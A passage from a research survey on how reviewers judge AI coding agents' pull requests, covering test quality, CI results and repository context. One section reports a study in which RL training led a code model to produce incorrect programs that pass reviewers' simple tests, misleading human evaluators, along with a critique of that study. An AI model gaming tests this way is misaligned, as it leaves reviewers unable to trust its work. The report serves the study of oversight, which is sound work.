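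The benchmark may also be stricter than the original projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original pull request, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the original code had missed. A maintainer might have accepted some of the patches that score zero.

FrontierCode 2.0's published scores can't be used to update METR's figure of 24 points, because they don't separate patches that failed the tests from patches that missed other blockers. They do show that the best models of late 2026 still fall well short of what these maintainers asked for. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, most models' scores fell much further than those of the top two. Larger code changes may be part of the reason, but Cognition also made the grading stricter.

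### The quality of tests that agents write

Agents often submit tests along with their code. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared Python test files from agent and human pull requests in the AIDev dataset, which ends in August 2025. Their program parsed each file and searched for certain patterns, many of which concern assertions, the statements that compare a result with what it should be. The table compares 24,941 human files with a random sample of 24,941 agent files.

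| Measure | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assertions, such as checks for an exact value | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Unclear assertions, which the program could not classify | 1.46% | 11.58% |
| Use of zero as an input | 11.2% | 27.7% |
| Use of a null (missing) value as an input | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| Signs of possible flakiness, per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Jhanglani and colleagues suggest that the unclear assertions are often misspelled or call functions that don't exist, which would confuse reviewers. But the category also includes legitimate helper functions defined by the project itself. Their program also could not handle the plain `assert` statements used with pytest, a popular testing tool, and they say this invalidates the direct comparison of assertion strength. The shop's test, `assert parse_price("1,299.00") == 129900`, checks an exact value, but the program would not have counted it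 as strong.

The figures on unusual inputs suggest that agents test zeros and missing values more often than people do. However, the program recognised assertions in 16% of the sampled agent files and only 7% of the human ones. Some of the difference may exist only because more of the agent files contained tests that the program could read.

The program found no negative numbers in either group. Jhanglani and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot shared by agents and people, but a bug in their program is a more likely cause. It searched for the constant −1, but Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, so the search could never find a match.

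The flakiness figures count suspicious patterns, such as random values and file access, both of which were more common in agents' tests. These patterns don't necessarily make a test flaky. A test that uses random numbers is stable if it always starts from the same seed, and many good tests need to open a file. The paper describes a plan to run a sample of suspicious tests 100 times each but reports no results from those runs, and Jhanglani and colleagues say elsewhere that they did not execute the tests. The study therefore doesn't show that agents' tests are flakier than people's.

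Meta ran the tests that its TestGen-LLM system generated. According to Bhati, in an evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of the tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Almost a quarter of the tests that built therefore failed or gave inconsistent results. The system filtered these out before recommending any tests to engineers, who accepted 73% of its recommendations. But a filter like this also discards any test that fails because it has found a real bug.

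Bhati also describes a 2026 study of tests that agents wrote while working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents wrote tests about as often when they failed to solve a task as when they solved it. Many of the tests helped the agent observe what the code did but included few checks against an expected result. Prompting agents to write more or fewer tests didn't significantly change the outcome. A reviewer therefore can't take the number of new tests as a sign that the code is correct.

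### Breaking the code on purpose

A better way to judge a test is to break the code deliberately and see whether the test fails. The operator of the healthcare platform did this by recreating specific failures and confirming that the matching checks caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told Ferris and Bonilla. Mutation testing tools automate this by making many small changes to the code, one at a time, and running the tests after each. If all the tests still pass after a change, that points to a gap in the tests.

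The results for the shop's new test would look like this:

| Deliberate change to `parse_price` | Result for "1,299.00" | Does the test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deleting commas | Error | Yes |
| Multiply by 10 instead of 100 | 12,990 cents | Yes |
| Cut off decimals (`int`) instead of rounding | 129,900 cents | No |

The last change matters because computers store many decimal numbers inexactly. With `int`, a price of "19.99" comes out as 1,998 cents instead of 1,999. The agent's test would not catch this error, so it is worth adding a test with a price like "19.99".

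FrontierCode uses a simpler version of the check. It runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail. This exposes tests that would pass whether or not the agent had solved the problem, but it can't establish much more, because a test can fail on the unfixed code without checking anything useful. For example, if the agent has added a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the unfixed code because the function isn't there.

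Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark that shows how much tests can miss. It evaluated AI-generated tests on 619 tasks, using tens of thousands of correct and incorrect patches. With the best setup, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix in 59% of tasks. They met that standard and also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9% of tasks. The second standard is very demanding because one wrong verdict fails the task. The patch labels came from existing tests, which can also be wrong.

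Deliberately breaking the code could easily miss the shop's pricing error as well. The agent's test fails on the original code, as FrontierCode requires, and a mutation tool that changes only the lines in the diff would never touch the German importer. To discover that no test covered German prices, someone would have had to delete the importer's second attempt at parsing a price before the agent began work, and then run the tests, which would all still have passed.

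## What reviewers do with tests and test results

Reviewers can get four kinds of evidence from tests: the test code, a pass or fail mark, the detailed output of a test run, and the means to run the code. In the online shop, the test code is `test_thousands_separator` and the mark is the green tick. The output would be a log that lists each test by name. The reviewer might also have a prompt for running the code, where typing `parse_price("12,50")` would return 125,000 cents. Only the prompt could have exposed the pricing error, and the reviewer would have had to think of trying a German price.

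Researchers have done controlled experiments on test code and on running code, but the evidence on pass and fail marks comes mostly from project records of comments and merges.

### Reading the tests first

Some developers recommend reading the tests before the production code (the code that users run), because tests show what a change is supposed to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) examined this advice in an online experiment with 92 participants, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, the small Java game that di Biase and colleagues also used. People had written the changes, and the researchers had planted most of the defects.

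The review tool randomly showed participants the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Participants who had both could switch between them with a button.

| Average per review | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
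| Defects found in tests | 40% | 17% | Not shown |
| Maintainability issues found in tests | 18% | 13% | Not shown |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who started with the tests found significantly more of the defects in the tests and significantly fewer of the maintainability issues in the production code. The other differences could be due to chance. The share of test defects found was about 2.4 times as high. Spadini and colleagues' figure of almost 250% more chances refers to the odds of finding a test defect.

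Participants spent similar amounts of time in either order, so those who began with the tests probably gave them attention that would otherwise have gone to names and structure in the production code. Two outside raters, who didn't know which order each reviewer had used, judged the comments equally good.

People who never saw the tests found as many production defects as people who read the tests first. Seeing test code therefore gave no measurable help with the defects that would reach users. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since each condition had only about 50 to 60 reviews. (The paper counts 154 reviews in its text, but its breakdown by condition adds up to more than 180.)

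Finding defects in tests may matter more when an agent wrote both the tests and the code, because a wrong test may repeat the code's mistake. In the shop, though, the agent's test was correct, so reading it first would not have helped.

Few developers follow the advice. In a separate survey of 103 developers, Spadini and colleagues found that 18% always or almost always start with the tests, while 40% never or almost never do. Many said that production code matters more, and one said that tests should come last because "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". Fifteen mentioned that their review tool lists files alphabetically.

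Six respondents said where they start depends on how well they know the code, and that they read the tests first when it is unfamiliar. This would apply to many agent pull requests. Nobody in the experiment knew JPacman's code beforehand, which is the situation in which these developers expect tests to help most, but starting with the tests did not help participants find more production defects.

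### How much attention test code gets

An earlier study by some of the same researchers covered more than 300,000 reviews of human-written code at Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. It found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files. But according to Bacchelli, a co-author, reviewers were only about half as likely to discuss a test file as a production file when a review included both.

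*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study with 68,892 pull requests from six large projects, including pandas, Spark and TensorFlow. It also compared reviews before and after each project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Overall, reviewers on GitHub wrote fewer comments than those in the original study but divided them more evenly between tests and production code. After projects adopted GitHub Actions, comments on tests dropped sharply, and the median pull request with test changes received none.

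A median of zero means that at least half of these pull requests had no comments on their tests, though the others may have had many. The content of the discussion also changed, with fewer comments about improving the tests or about defects.

Reviewers may have decided that tests need less attention once a service runs them automatically. This would be a mistake, since a test can pass without checking the right thing. But the before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that GitHub Actions caused the drop. Projects change in other ways over the years, and some may already have run their tests on another CI service, so the switch would have given their reviewers little new information.

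The six projects adopted GitHub Actions between August 2019 and August 2023, so the decline probably has little to do with coding agents. Sun and colleagues warn researchers not to blame AI tools for changes in review that older automation may have caused.

They also found that a reviewer's first comment was usually on a production file, and that the amount of changed production code mattered much more here than GitHub Actions did. Bouraffa and colleagues similarly found that most reviewers who departed from alphabetical order started with production files. Comments are weak evidence of reading order, but both results suggest that reviewers will look at the tests in a large agent pull request late, if at all.

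### Tests for patches with a machine's name on them

Reviewers might look more closely at tests if they believe a machine wrote the code. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) tracked the eye movements of ten students who each reviewed six bug fixes for JFreeChart, a Java charting library. The researchers randomly labeled three of each student's patches as written by a repair program called jGenProg and three as written by a human developer. A repair program had actually written two of the six.

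Students spent more time on the tests when a patch was labeled as written by a program, and more time on the production code when it was labeled as written by a human. They spent almost the same total time on each patch either way, just under six minutes.

The shift in attention made no clear difference to the students' verdicts. They judged 65% of machine-labeled patches correctly, compared with 60% of human-labeled ones, and accepted 60% of machine-labeled patches, compared with 52% of human-labeled ones. Neither difference was significant, but with about 30 reviews per label, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

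Even the shift in where people looked is uncertain. Bertram and colleagues report p < 0.05 for their overall test of the label's effect, but the statistic they print (F = 2.149, with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. Either the printed numbers contain an error or the result isn't significant. Their separate comparison for production code does support a shift.

If the shift is real, it made sense in 2020, because repair programs then often produced patches that passed the available tests without fixing the underlying problem. Reviewers therefore had good reason to check what the tests covered. Reviewers who use coding agents every day may behave differently.

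### Passing builds, comments and merges

In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) examined 578,000 automated builds of pull requests in open-source projects. They concluded that passing builds encourage more people to take part in review. They counted a build as reviewed if its changes had at least one comment. Dividing their published counts gives the share reviewed for each result:

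| Build result | Builds | Builds with review comments | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |
| Canceled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34.3% |

Changes that passed and changes that failed were equally likely to draw comments. Passing builds had more reviews in total mainly because there were four times as many of them. A smaller share of errored builds drew comments, and this difference may be real, since these builds usually stopped before the tests could run and gave reviewers little to discuss.

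Rahman and Roy also checked whether the number of comments on a pull request changed after each build. Of the 8,870 pull requests where it did, 64% had such a change after a passing build. Since 69% of all builds passed, this doesn't suggest that passing builds prompt more discussion than other builds.

The study's best model for predicting which builds would lead to new comments was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also used the number of changed files and earlier comments, so a build's result alone is probably a weak predictor of whether discussion will follow.

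Other research suggests that CI reduces discussion. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis CI. After adoption, developers discussed pull requests less but updated them about as often during review. The researchers infer that developers did the same work with less communication.

None of these comment counts measure accuracy. A green tick might let reviewers stop looking for crashes and think about how the change affects other code, which could help them find more serious defects. It might instead make them skim and miss more defects. Reviewers could write fewer comments in either case, so the counts can't distinguish between the two.

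Merge decisions have a clearer link to build results. *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration* (Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) analysed 64,865 pull request discussions from 69 open-source projects and found that projects merged pull requests with passing builds more often. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) summarises this result as 1.5 times as often. It also cites a 2016 study in which breaking the build made rejection 89.6% more likely.

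Zampetti and colleagues found that other aspects of the process mattered more than the build result. The association between passing and merging is also no evidence that a pass makes reviewers less careful, because code that fails its tests is often wrong and many projects don't allow anyone to merge it until it passes. To learn whether reviewers rely too much on passes, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers approve flawed changes that pass.

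### Failing builds and what the output adds

Developers often suspect that a failing build result is wrong. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 66,932 reviews from 2012 to 2022 in OpenStack, a group of open-source cloud computing projects. In 55% of the reviews with a failing build, someone reran CI without changing the code. Of the versions of a change that failed and had CI rerun, 42% eventually passed.

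Developers rarely reran builds that had passed. They requested a rerun for 26% of the versions with a failure but only 3% of those with nothing but passes. Over half of the passing builds they reran included failures in optional tests, which don't count towards the result.

Rerunning only the failed tests makes passing results less reliable, because passes that happened by luck go uncorrected. People who do this may also let an intermittent defect through because they mistake it for a flaky test.

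The detailed output can help reviewers decide whether to take a failure seriously. Developers surveyed by Zampetti and colleagues described merging pull requests marked as failing when the cause was a minor warning from a tool that checks code without running it. The same red cross appears for such a warning and for a broken payment function, so the reviewer has to open the log to tell which it is.

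When the tests pass, the log could show which ones ran, and the shop's reviewer might notice that no test name mentions Germany or the importer. None of the experiments described here measured whether reviewers who see such logs find more defects than those who see only a pass or fail mark. Bertram and colleagues gave all their participants the names of the failing tests, so their study had no group that saw only the mark.

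### Watching AI-written code run

A reviewer who runs code has to choose an input, add print statements for intermediate values, and match each printed value to a line of code. Live programming removes most of this work by showing the values next to each line and updating them as the code changes.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing live values helps people judge code from the AI models of the time, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight used an editor that showed live values, and nine used the same editor with a button for running the code instead. Both groups could run code, so the experiment compared easier and harder ways of seeing what it did.

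Participants had ten minutes for each of two main tasks, and each task came with five AI-written suggestions. One task required a function that finds the most common pair of letters in a text and picks the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions for it was correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

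Three people submitted a wrong solution to the letter task without noticing the error, which Ferdowsi and colleagues call over-reliance on the AI. In the data task, three people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. The researchers call this under-reliance, though these people hadn't rejected correct code. All six were in the group without live values.

The difference between the groups was not significant for either task (p = .206 for each). The six failures came from five people, one of whom failed both tasks. Five of the nine participants without live values failed at least one task, compared with none of the eight with live values (p ≈ .03). But this comparison combines two opposite kinds of failure and uses a grouping chosen after the results were known, so it is only a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

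The recordings suggest how live values might help. One of the three people who submitted wrong solutions never ran the code. The other two tried a single suggestion on the sample text and didn't notice that two pairs of letters were tied. Five of the eight people with live values spotted the problem because they saw equal counts for the two pairs while the code ran. Only one person in the other group found it from such intermediate values.

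This worked because the sample text contained a tie. In the shop, a reviewer watching live values for "1,299.00" would see the comma disappear and the correct price come out, and would have no reason to worry. To find the problem, someone would still have to think of entering "12,50". The experiment also used short, self-contained functions, whereas running an agent's change to a large project may require a database, test accounts and other services.

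In the data task, people who saw live values spent a median of 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for people who didn't (p = .02). This saves effort if the values reveal the problem, but reviewers also read code to find maintainability issues, which the values don't show.

### Programs that pass the reviewer's own tests

Reviewers who can run code may still choose tests that are too easy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students with Python experience judged AI-written solutions to programming puzzles. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. A much larger set of hidden tests, averaging 34 per puzzle, determined whether the program was correct.

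The programs came from two versions of DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model even for its time. Wen and colleagues had trained one version further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They wanted to reward the model for writing programs that people would approve, but had too few human judgments to do so directly. In a pilot study, people had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each puzzle.

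| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, as a share of incorrect programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts of either kind | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The students approved more programs after the training, although the model had barely improved at solving the puzzles. They also spent slightly longer on each program, so lack of effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes. Nine of the ten made more errors with the retrained model, but the result only just reached statistical significance (p = .049).

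Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, but incorrect programs from the retrained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so students relied even more on testing. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for passing all the hidden tests, its incorrect programs misled people far less often.

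Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to reward bad shortcuts. They corrected the problems in one of the original experiments, which also included a reading comprehension task, and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

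The criticism mainly concerns whether normal training would produce such a model. The students' verdicts may still be relevant to review, because they suggest that people who check code with a few simple tests are easy to fool when the code has been selected for passing simple tests. Coding agents can create similar conditions without special training when they revise their code until a project's tests pass.

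The error rates themselves are out of date. The model was far weaker than the agents of late 2026, and the students judged puzzle solutions rather than changes to a project they knew. Current agents presumably make fewer mistakes a simple test would catch, but no study described here has measured how many of their remaining mistakes get past a reviewer's own tests.

Writing tests during review doesn't clearly help with human-written code either. Spadini and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing tests during code inspections brought neither large gains nor large losses.

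### What a direct experiment on CI results would need

None of the studies described here randomly showed CI results to some reviewers of agent pull requests and hid them from others. METR told its maintainers that every patch had passed, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked people how they would respond to a passing result. Spadini and colleagues hid test code from some reviewers but did not compare reviews with and without a test result.

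The closest evidence that a passing result can lead people to approve flawed code comes from the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment and the two participants in the live-programming study who trusted a single run. Both groups had run the code themselves. A green tick from CI might have less influence, because reviewers see one on most changes, or more, because it summarizes hundreds of tests. The existing results aren't enough to estimate the size of the effect, or even to be sure of its direction.

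A direct experiment would have to measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Suppose 1,000 agent pull requests have all passed CI and 280 of them are flawed. The table uses invented error rates to show what might happen if reviewers became more trusting when they saw that CI had passed.

| | Tick hidden | Tick shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 30% of 280 = 84 | 40% of 280 = 112 |
| Wrong rejections | 20% of 720 = 144 | 10% of 720 = 72 |
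| All wrong verdicts | 228 | 184 |

Showing the tick would reduce the total number of mistakes but let 28 more flawed changes through. A team that handles payments might prefer to hide it until the reviewer has reached a first verdict, while a team building a prototype might show it from the start to save time.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than previous ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 360 reviews of flawed changes in each group, and more if each person reviewed several changes. Spadini and colleagues had at most about 60 reviews per condition.

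## What the rest of the repository adds to the diff

A reviewer can read every changed line, see every test pass and still miss a defect that depends on code the agent never touched. Developers say they need to know the surrounding code to find defects, and AI reviewers find fewer of the defects that the diff alone doesn't reveal. It is much less clear whether people find more defects when a tool shows them more of the repository, because the few experiments that have tested this were tiny.

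### A correct-looking diff and an unchanged caller

Suppose the online shop's product page says "None left" for some products. A coding agent finds that a function returns `None` when a product has no stock record, and changes the result to zero:

```diff
 shop/stock.py
 def units_left(product_id):
-    """Return units in stock, or None if there is no record."""
+    """Return units in stock, or 0 if there is no record."""
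     record = stock_records.get(product_id)
-    return record.units if record else None
+    return record.units if record else 0
```

The new code does what its description promises, the page now says "0 left", and all tests pass. But `orders.py`, which isn't in the diff, contains a caller (code that uses the function):

```python
left = units_left(product_id)
if left is None:
    return order_from_supplier(product_id)
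if left == 0:
    return "Sold out"
```

The shop keeps no stock records for furniture that a supplier makes to order. The caller used to recognise these products by the `None` and pass the order on. Now it gets a zero, so customers see "Sold out" for every made-to-order table and chair.

An edit this small could contain several kinds of defect, and a reviewer would need different information to find each one:

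| What the reviewer needs | Example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Only the diff | The agent mixes up the two results and returns 0 for products that do have a record |
| Other files | `orders.py` relies on `None` to recognise made-to-order furniture |
| Project knowledge | A partner shop reads these numbers and has agreed with the owners that a missing number means "call us" |
| A run of the code | The real stock system returns an empty record for unknown products, so the page still says "None left" |

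Finding the pricing error in the German importer also required reading another file. METR's maintainers had a category for patches that broke other code in this way.

Where the edits fall partly determines whether a defect is visible in the diff. If the agent had also reworded the "Sold out" message, the diff would probably have shown the check for `None` three lines above it.

### What reviewers say they need

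Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 Microsoft programmers for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. One programmer explained that even a small change in unfamiliar code can require reading far more code than the change itself.

The programmers also rated finding defects as the aim of review that requires the most understanding. Yet only 78 of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted concerned defects, and most of those pointed out simple mistakes in logic. Some interviewees admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. Bacchelli and Bird conclude that reviewers miss deeper defects because they don't understand the code well enough. This is plausible, but simple mistakes may also be more common.

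To fill the gaps, these reviewers read the author's description, tried running the code or sent emails. In 20% to 40% of cases, they talked to the author in person. With an agent pull request, the closest equivalent is to ask the developer who gave the agent its task, but that developer may never have opened `orders.py`.

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (2018), sorted 900 review comments from three large open-source projects by the information reviewers asked for, and found seven kinds. For example, reviewers asked where else the project uses the methods and variables that a change declares or modifies. Asking that would have exposed the furniture problem. But review comments include only the questions reviewers thought to ask, and a reviewer who assumes that only the product page uses `units_left` has no reason to ask where else it is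 used.

### How quickly reviewers learn an area

Reviewers who know the code seem to write much more useful comments. Czerwonka and colleagues report that when Microsoft developers reviewed a part of the code for the first time, whoever wrote the change considered 33% of the comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the share was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

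These figures don't measure the detection rate, since an author can also find a comment about naming useful. Some of the improvement may come from selection, if teams stopped asking for reviews from people whose first comments had been unhelpful.

A 2016 study that Farrag cites found that parts of a program had more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. The parts that lack experts could also be more prone to defects for other reasons.

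Unfamiliar code may also help explain why a smaller share of review comments at Microsoft were useful in changes of 20 or more files, since a reviewer is less likely to know all the code that such a change touches. But the share could also fall because reviewers add more minor remarks to large changes, so a lower share doesn't show that they miss more defects.

People wrote the code in all of this research, and many reviewers had presumably learned an area by working on it themselves. If agents write most of a project's code, reviewers will have fewer chances to learn that way. The Microsoft figures are somewhat reassuring, because reviewers reached the usual level after three or four reviews of the same area. However, those reviewers could learn from authors who understood their own changes.

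### How CRBugBench collected its bugs

The most detailed evidence on defects beyond the diff concerns AI reviewers. CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 1,800 review tasks, each based on a pull request with a known bug. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two very large repositories at one company. The open-source tasks date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code.

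Half of the open-source bugs are ones that human reviewers caught before merging. To find them, the researchers searched review discussions for comments about bugs that the pull request's author then fixed. The other half got past the original reviewers and were reported and fixed later. The researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace each of those fixes to the pull request that introduced the bug.

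| Stage | Caught in review | Caught after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 1,436,120 comment threads | 195,075 pull requests that looked like fixes |
| After simple filters | 472,039 threads | 57,725 fixes with a described issue |
| After sampling and sorting by an AI model | 865 bugs | 10,784 fixes |
| After tracing fixes to their source and checking again | – | 689 bugs |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 500 |

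Yang and colleagues inspected 40 of the collected bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have found with the available information.

Each AI reviewer received the whole repository as it stood at the time, the diff, and the pull request's title and description. The reviewer was not told that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings from most to least serious, and three AI models decided by majority vote whether any of the top five described the known bug.

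### Where AI reviewers miss bugs

Claude Opus 5 had the highest detection rate on the open-source tasks, at 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yang and colleagues date this improvement to between February and July 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best AI reviewers in December probably find more.

An AI model labelled each bug by whether a reviewer could see it in the diff or would need project knowledge, other files or to run the code. The visible bugs had 2.621 times the odds of being found, after the researchers adjusted for the size and type of the change, the severity of the bug and other factors. At that ratio, a reviewer who found half of the other bugs would find about 72% of comparable visible ones. The labels are imperfect, since people and the model agreed only moderately well on which bugs were visible. Such errors would normally make the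 measured difference too small.

The figure of 2.621 shows that bugs beyond the diff are harder to find even for a reviewer that can open every file. It does not measure the effect of giving or withholding context, because the reviewers had the whole repository.

One reason may be that the reviewers spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code, according to records of their work. Running code sometimes helped. In one task, Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and built part of the program, which proved that a required file was missing from the finished product.

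The AI reviewers opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. We can't infer much from this about whether they read unchanged callers, because the file with the defect is normally one that the pull request changed. In the furniture example, a reviewer could open `stock.py`, study `units_left` closely and never look at `orders.py`.

Larger diffs also made bugs harder to find, with an odds ratio of 0.591 for each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. Because the scale is logarithmic, that increase isn't a fixed number of lines. A reviewer that found 70% of bugs in changes of average size would find about 58% in changes one standard deviation larger on this scale. Bugs were also harder to find in pull requests that mixed source code, tests and configuration (odds ratio 0.795). The size of the repository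 made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the size of the change.

### Why the company's code was harder

Detection rates fell by up to 25.5% when the same AI reviewers worked on the company's code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference accounts for 20% of the drop in detection.

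A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the detection rate is about 20 percentage points higher for visible bugs, reducing their share of all bugs by 23 points lowers the overall rate by almost five points. That is around a fifth of the drop, if the 25.5% is also in percentage points, so most of the gap has other causes. The researchers suggest that the company's code requires specialised knowledge that wasn't in the models' training data. New employees may lack this knowledge too, but they can ask colleagues.

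Even 22.8% may overstate how often a bug is visible in the diff. Human reviewers found half of the open-source bugs, and they would have noticed visible ones more easily. SZZ, used to trace the other half, is more likely to find bugs that someone fixed by editing the lines that caused them. A repair to `orders.py` would lead SZZ to the wrong change, as with the German importer, and later checks would probably discard the case. CRBugBench therefore probably has too few of the defects that most require repository context.

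### What CRBugBench says about human reviewers

Yang and colleagues write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 catches 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because the researchers took 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed. Nobody reviewed anything for the benchmark itself, so the 50% is not a measured detection rate.

The combined figure depends on the same choice. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those they had missed. Counting every caught bug as found gives 50% + 0.5 × 64.2%, which is 82.1%. With the same rates and a different mix of tasks, the results would look like this:

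| Share of tasks with bugs that people had caught | "Humans alone" | Claude Opus 5 alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 50% (as in CRBugBench) | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |

With the last mix, people would seem to outperform the best AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues found almost equal numbers of the two kinds of bug while building the benchmark (49.7% and 50.3%), but these counts depend on how thoroughly they searched for each kind. The 64.2% is the useful part of the result because it shows that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that people missed.

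The researchers also tested whether the same factors affect people and AI reviewers differently. They report that people were better at catching maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.702) and worse at catching severe bugs (0.450) and reliability bugs (0.591). They don't report a difference between people and AI reviewers in the effect of diff size, so CRBugBench provides no estimate of how size affects human reviewers. The odds ratio for larger diffs, which is coincidentally also 0.591, applies only to AI reviewers.

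Even a reported difference would have been hard to interpret. The researchers counted a bug as missed if someone fixed it after merging. Users are more likely to report severe bugs than maintainability problems, so the missed group would contain a higher proportion of severe bugs even if reviewers caught both kinds equally often. The method could also distort an effect of size. When several pull requests had contributed lines that a fix later changed, the researchers attributed the bug to the one with the most such lines, which was more likely to be a large one. This could make human reviewers seem worse at reviewing large changes than they are.

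### How often reviewers point to code outside the change

Farrag (2026) measured how people use repository context when they review agents' code. The study covers 92,042 comments on agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026 in 2,034 open-source repositories. A program identified the names of files, functions and other items in each comment and checked whether they already existed in parts of the repository that the pull request hadn't changed.

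It found such a reference in 6.5% of the comments. In one project, a reviewer wrote only that the agent should use an existing function, `rootedParentOf`, from a file the agent hadn't touched. Chance matches can't explain the result, because the same names matched items in unrelated repositories of similar size for only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments.

The true share is probably higher than 6.5%. In a check of 600 comments, the program found only 43.6% of the real references overall, and 59.3% of those on agent pull requests. About 82% of the references it flagged on agent pull requests were real. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives 6.5% × 0.82 ÷ 0.59, or roughly 9%. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on a small number of missed references.

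Comments referred to outside code more often in larger repositories. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 5% of comments referred to outside code in a repository with 100 code files, about 6.6% would in one with 1,000. Most of the rise occurred between small and mid-sized repositories. Above 1,500 files, the estimated change was close to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a further rise or a fall.

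The rise may occur because a larger repository has more helpers and conventions to mention. Agents may also see a smaller part of a large repository and need more pointers. If so, the rise should be steeper for agent pull requests than for human ones in the same repositories. It was slightly steeper in Farrag's main comparison (by a factor of 1.15), but the difference almost vanished when the analysis compared pull requests from the same repository and month, so the study found no robust difference between the two groups. As in other comparisons of this kind, some of the human group's code may have come from agents.

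Reviewers who belonged to a project didn't mention outside code more often than newcomers, so a reference to another file isn't a reliable sign of deep knowledge. It also doesn't mean that the reviewer found a defect. For example, telling an agent to reuse a function prevents duplicate code, which is usually a maintainability issue. The 6.5% is therefore evidence that reviewers look beyond the diff, but not a measure of how many defects they find by doing so.

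### An experiment with a change-impact tool

If reviewers need to know what else a change affects, change-impact analysis could show them. It starts from the changed lines and follows the program's logic to other code whose behaviour those lines might alter. Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes (2019), in *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, tested this with eight graduate students and three professional developers, who completed 96 short reviews of human-written JavaScript code.

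The participants used three views. One was an ordinary diff like GitHub's. Another added a traditional impact analysis, which marks everything that depends on a changed line. The third used the researchers' tool, SemCIA, which sorts the effects into types, such as changed function calls and changed values, and ignores edits that can't alter behaviour. Participants looked for a planted bug in three of the tasks, and for every call to a function whose behaviour had changed in the fourth. They had seven minutes for each review.

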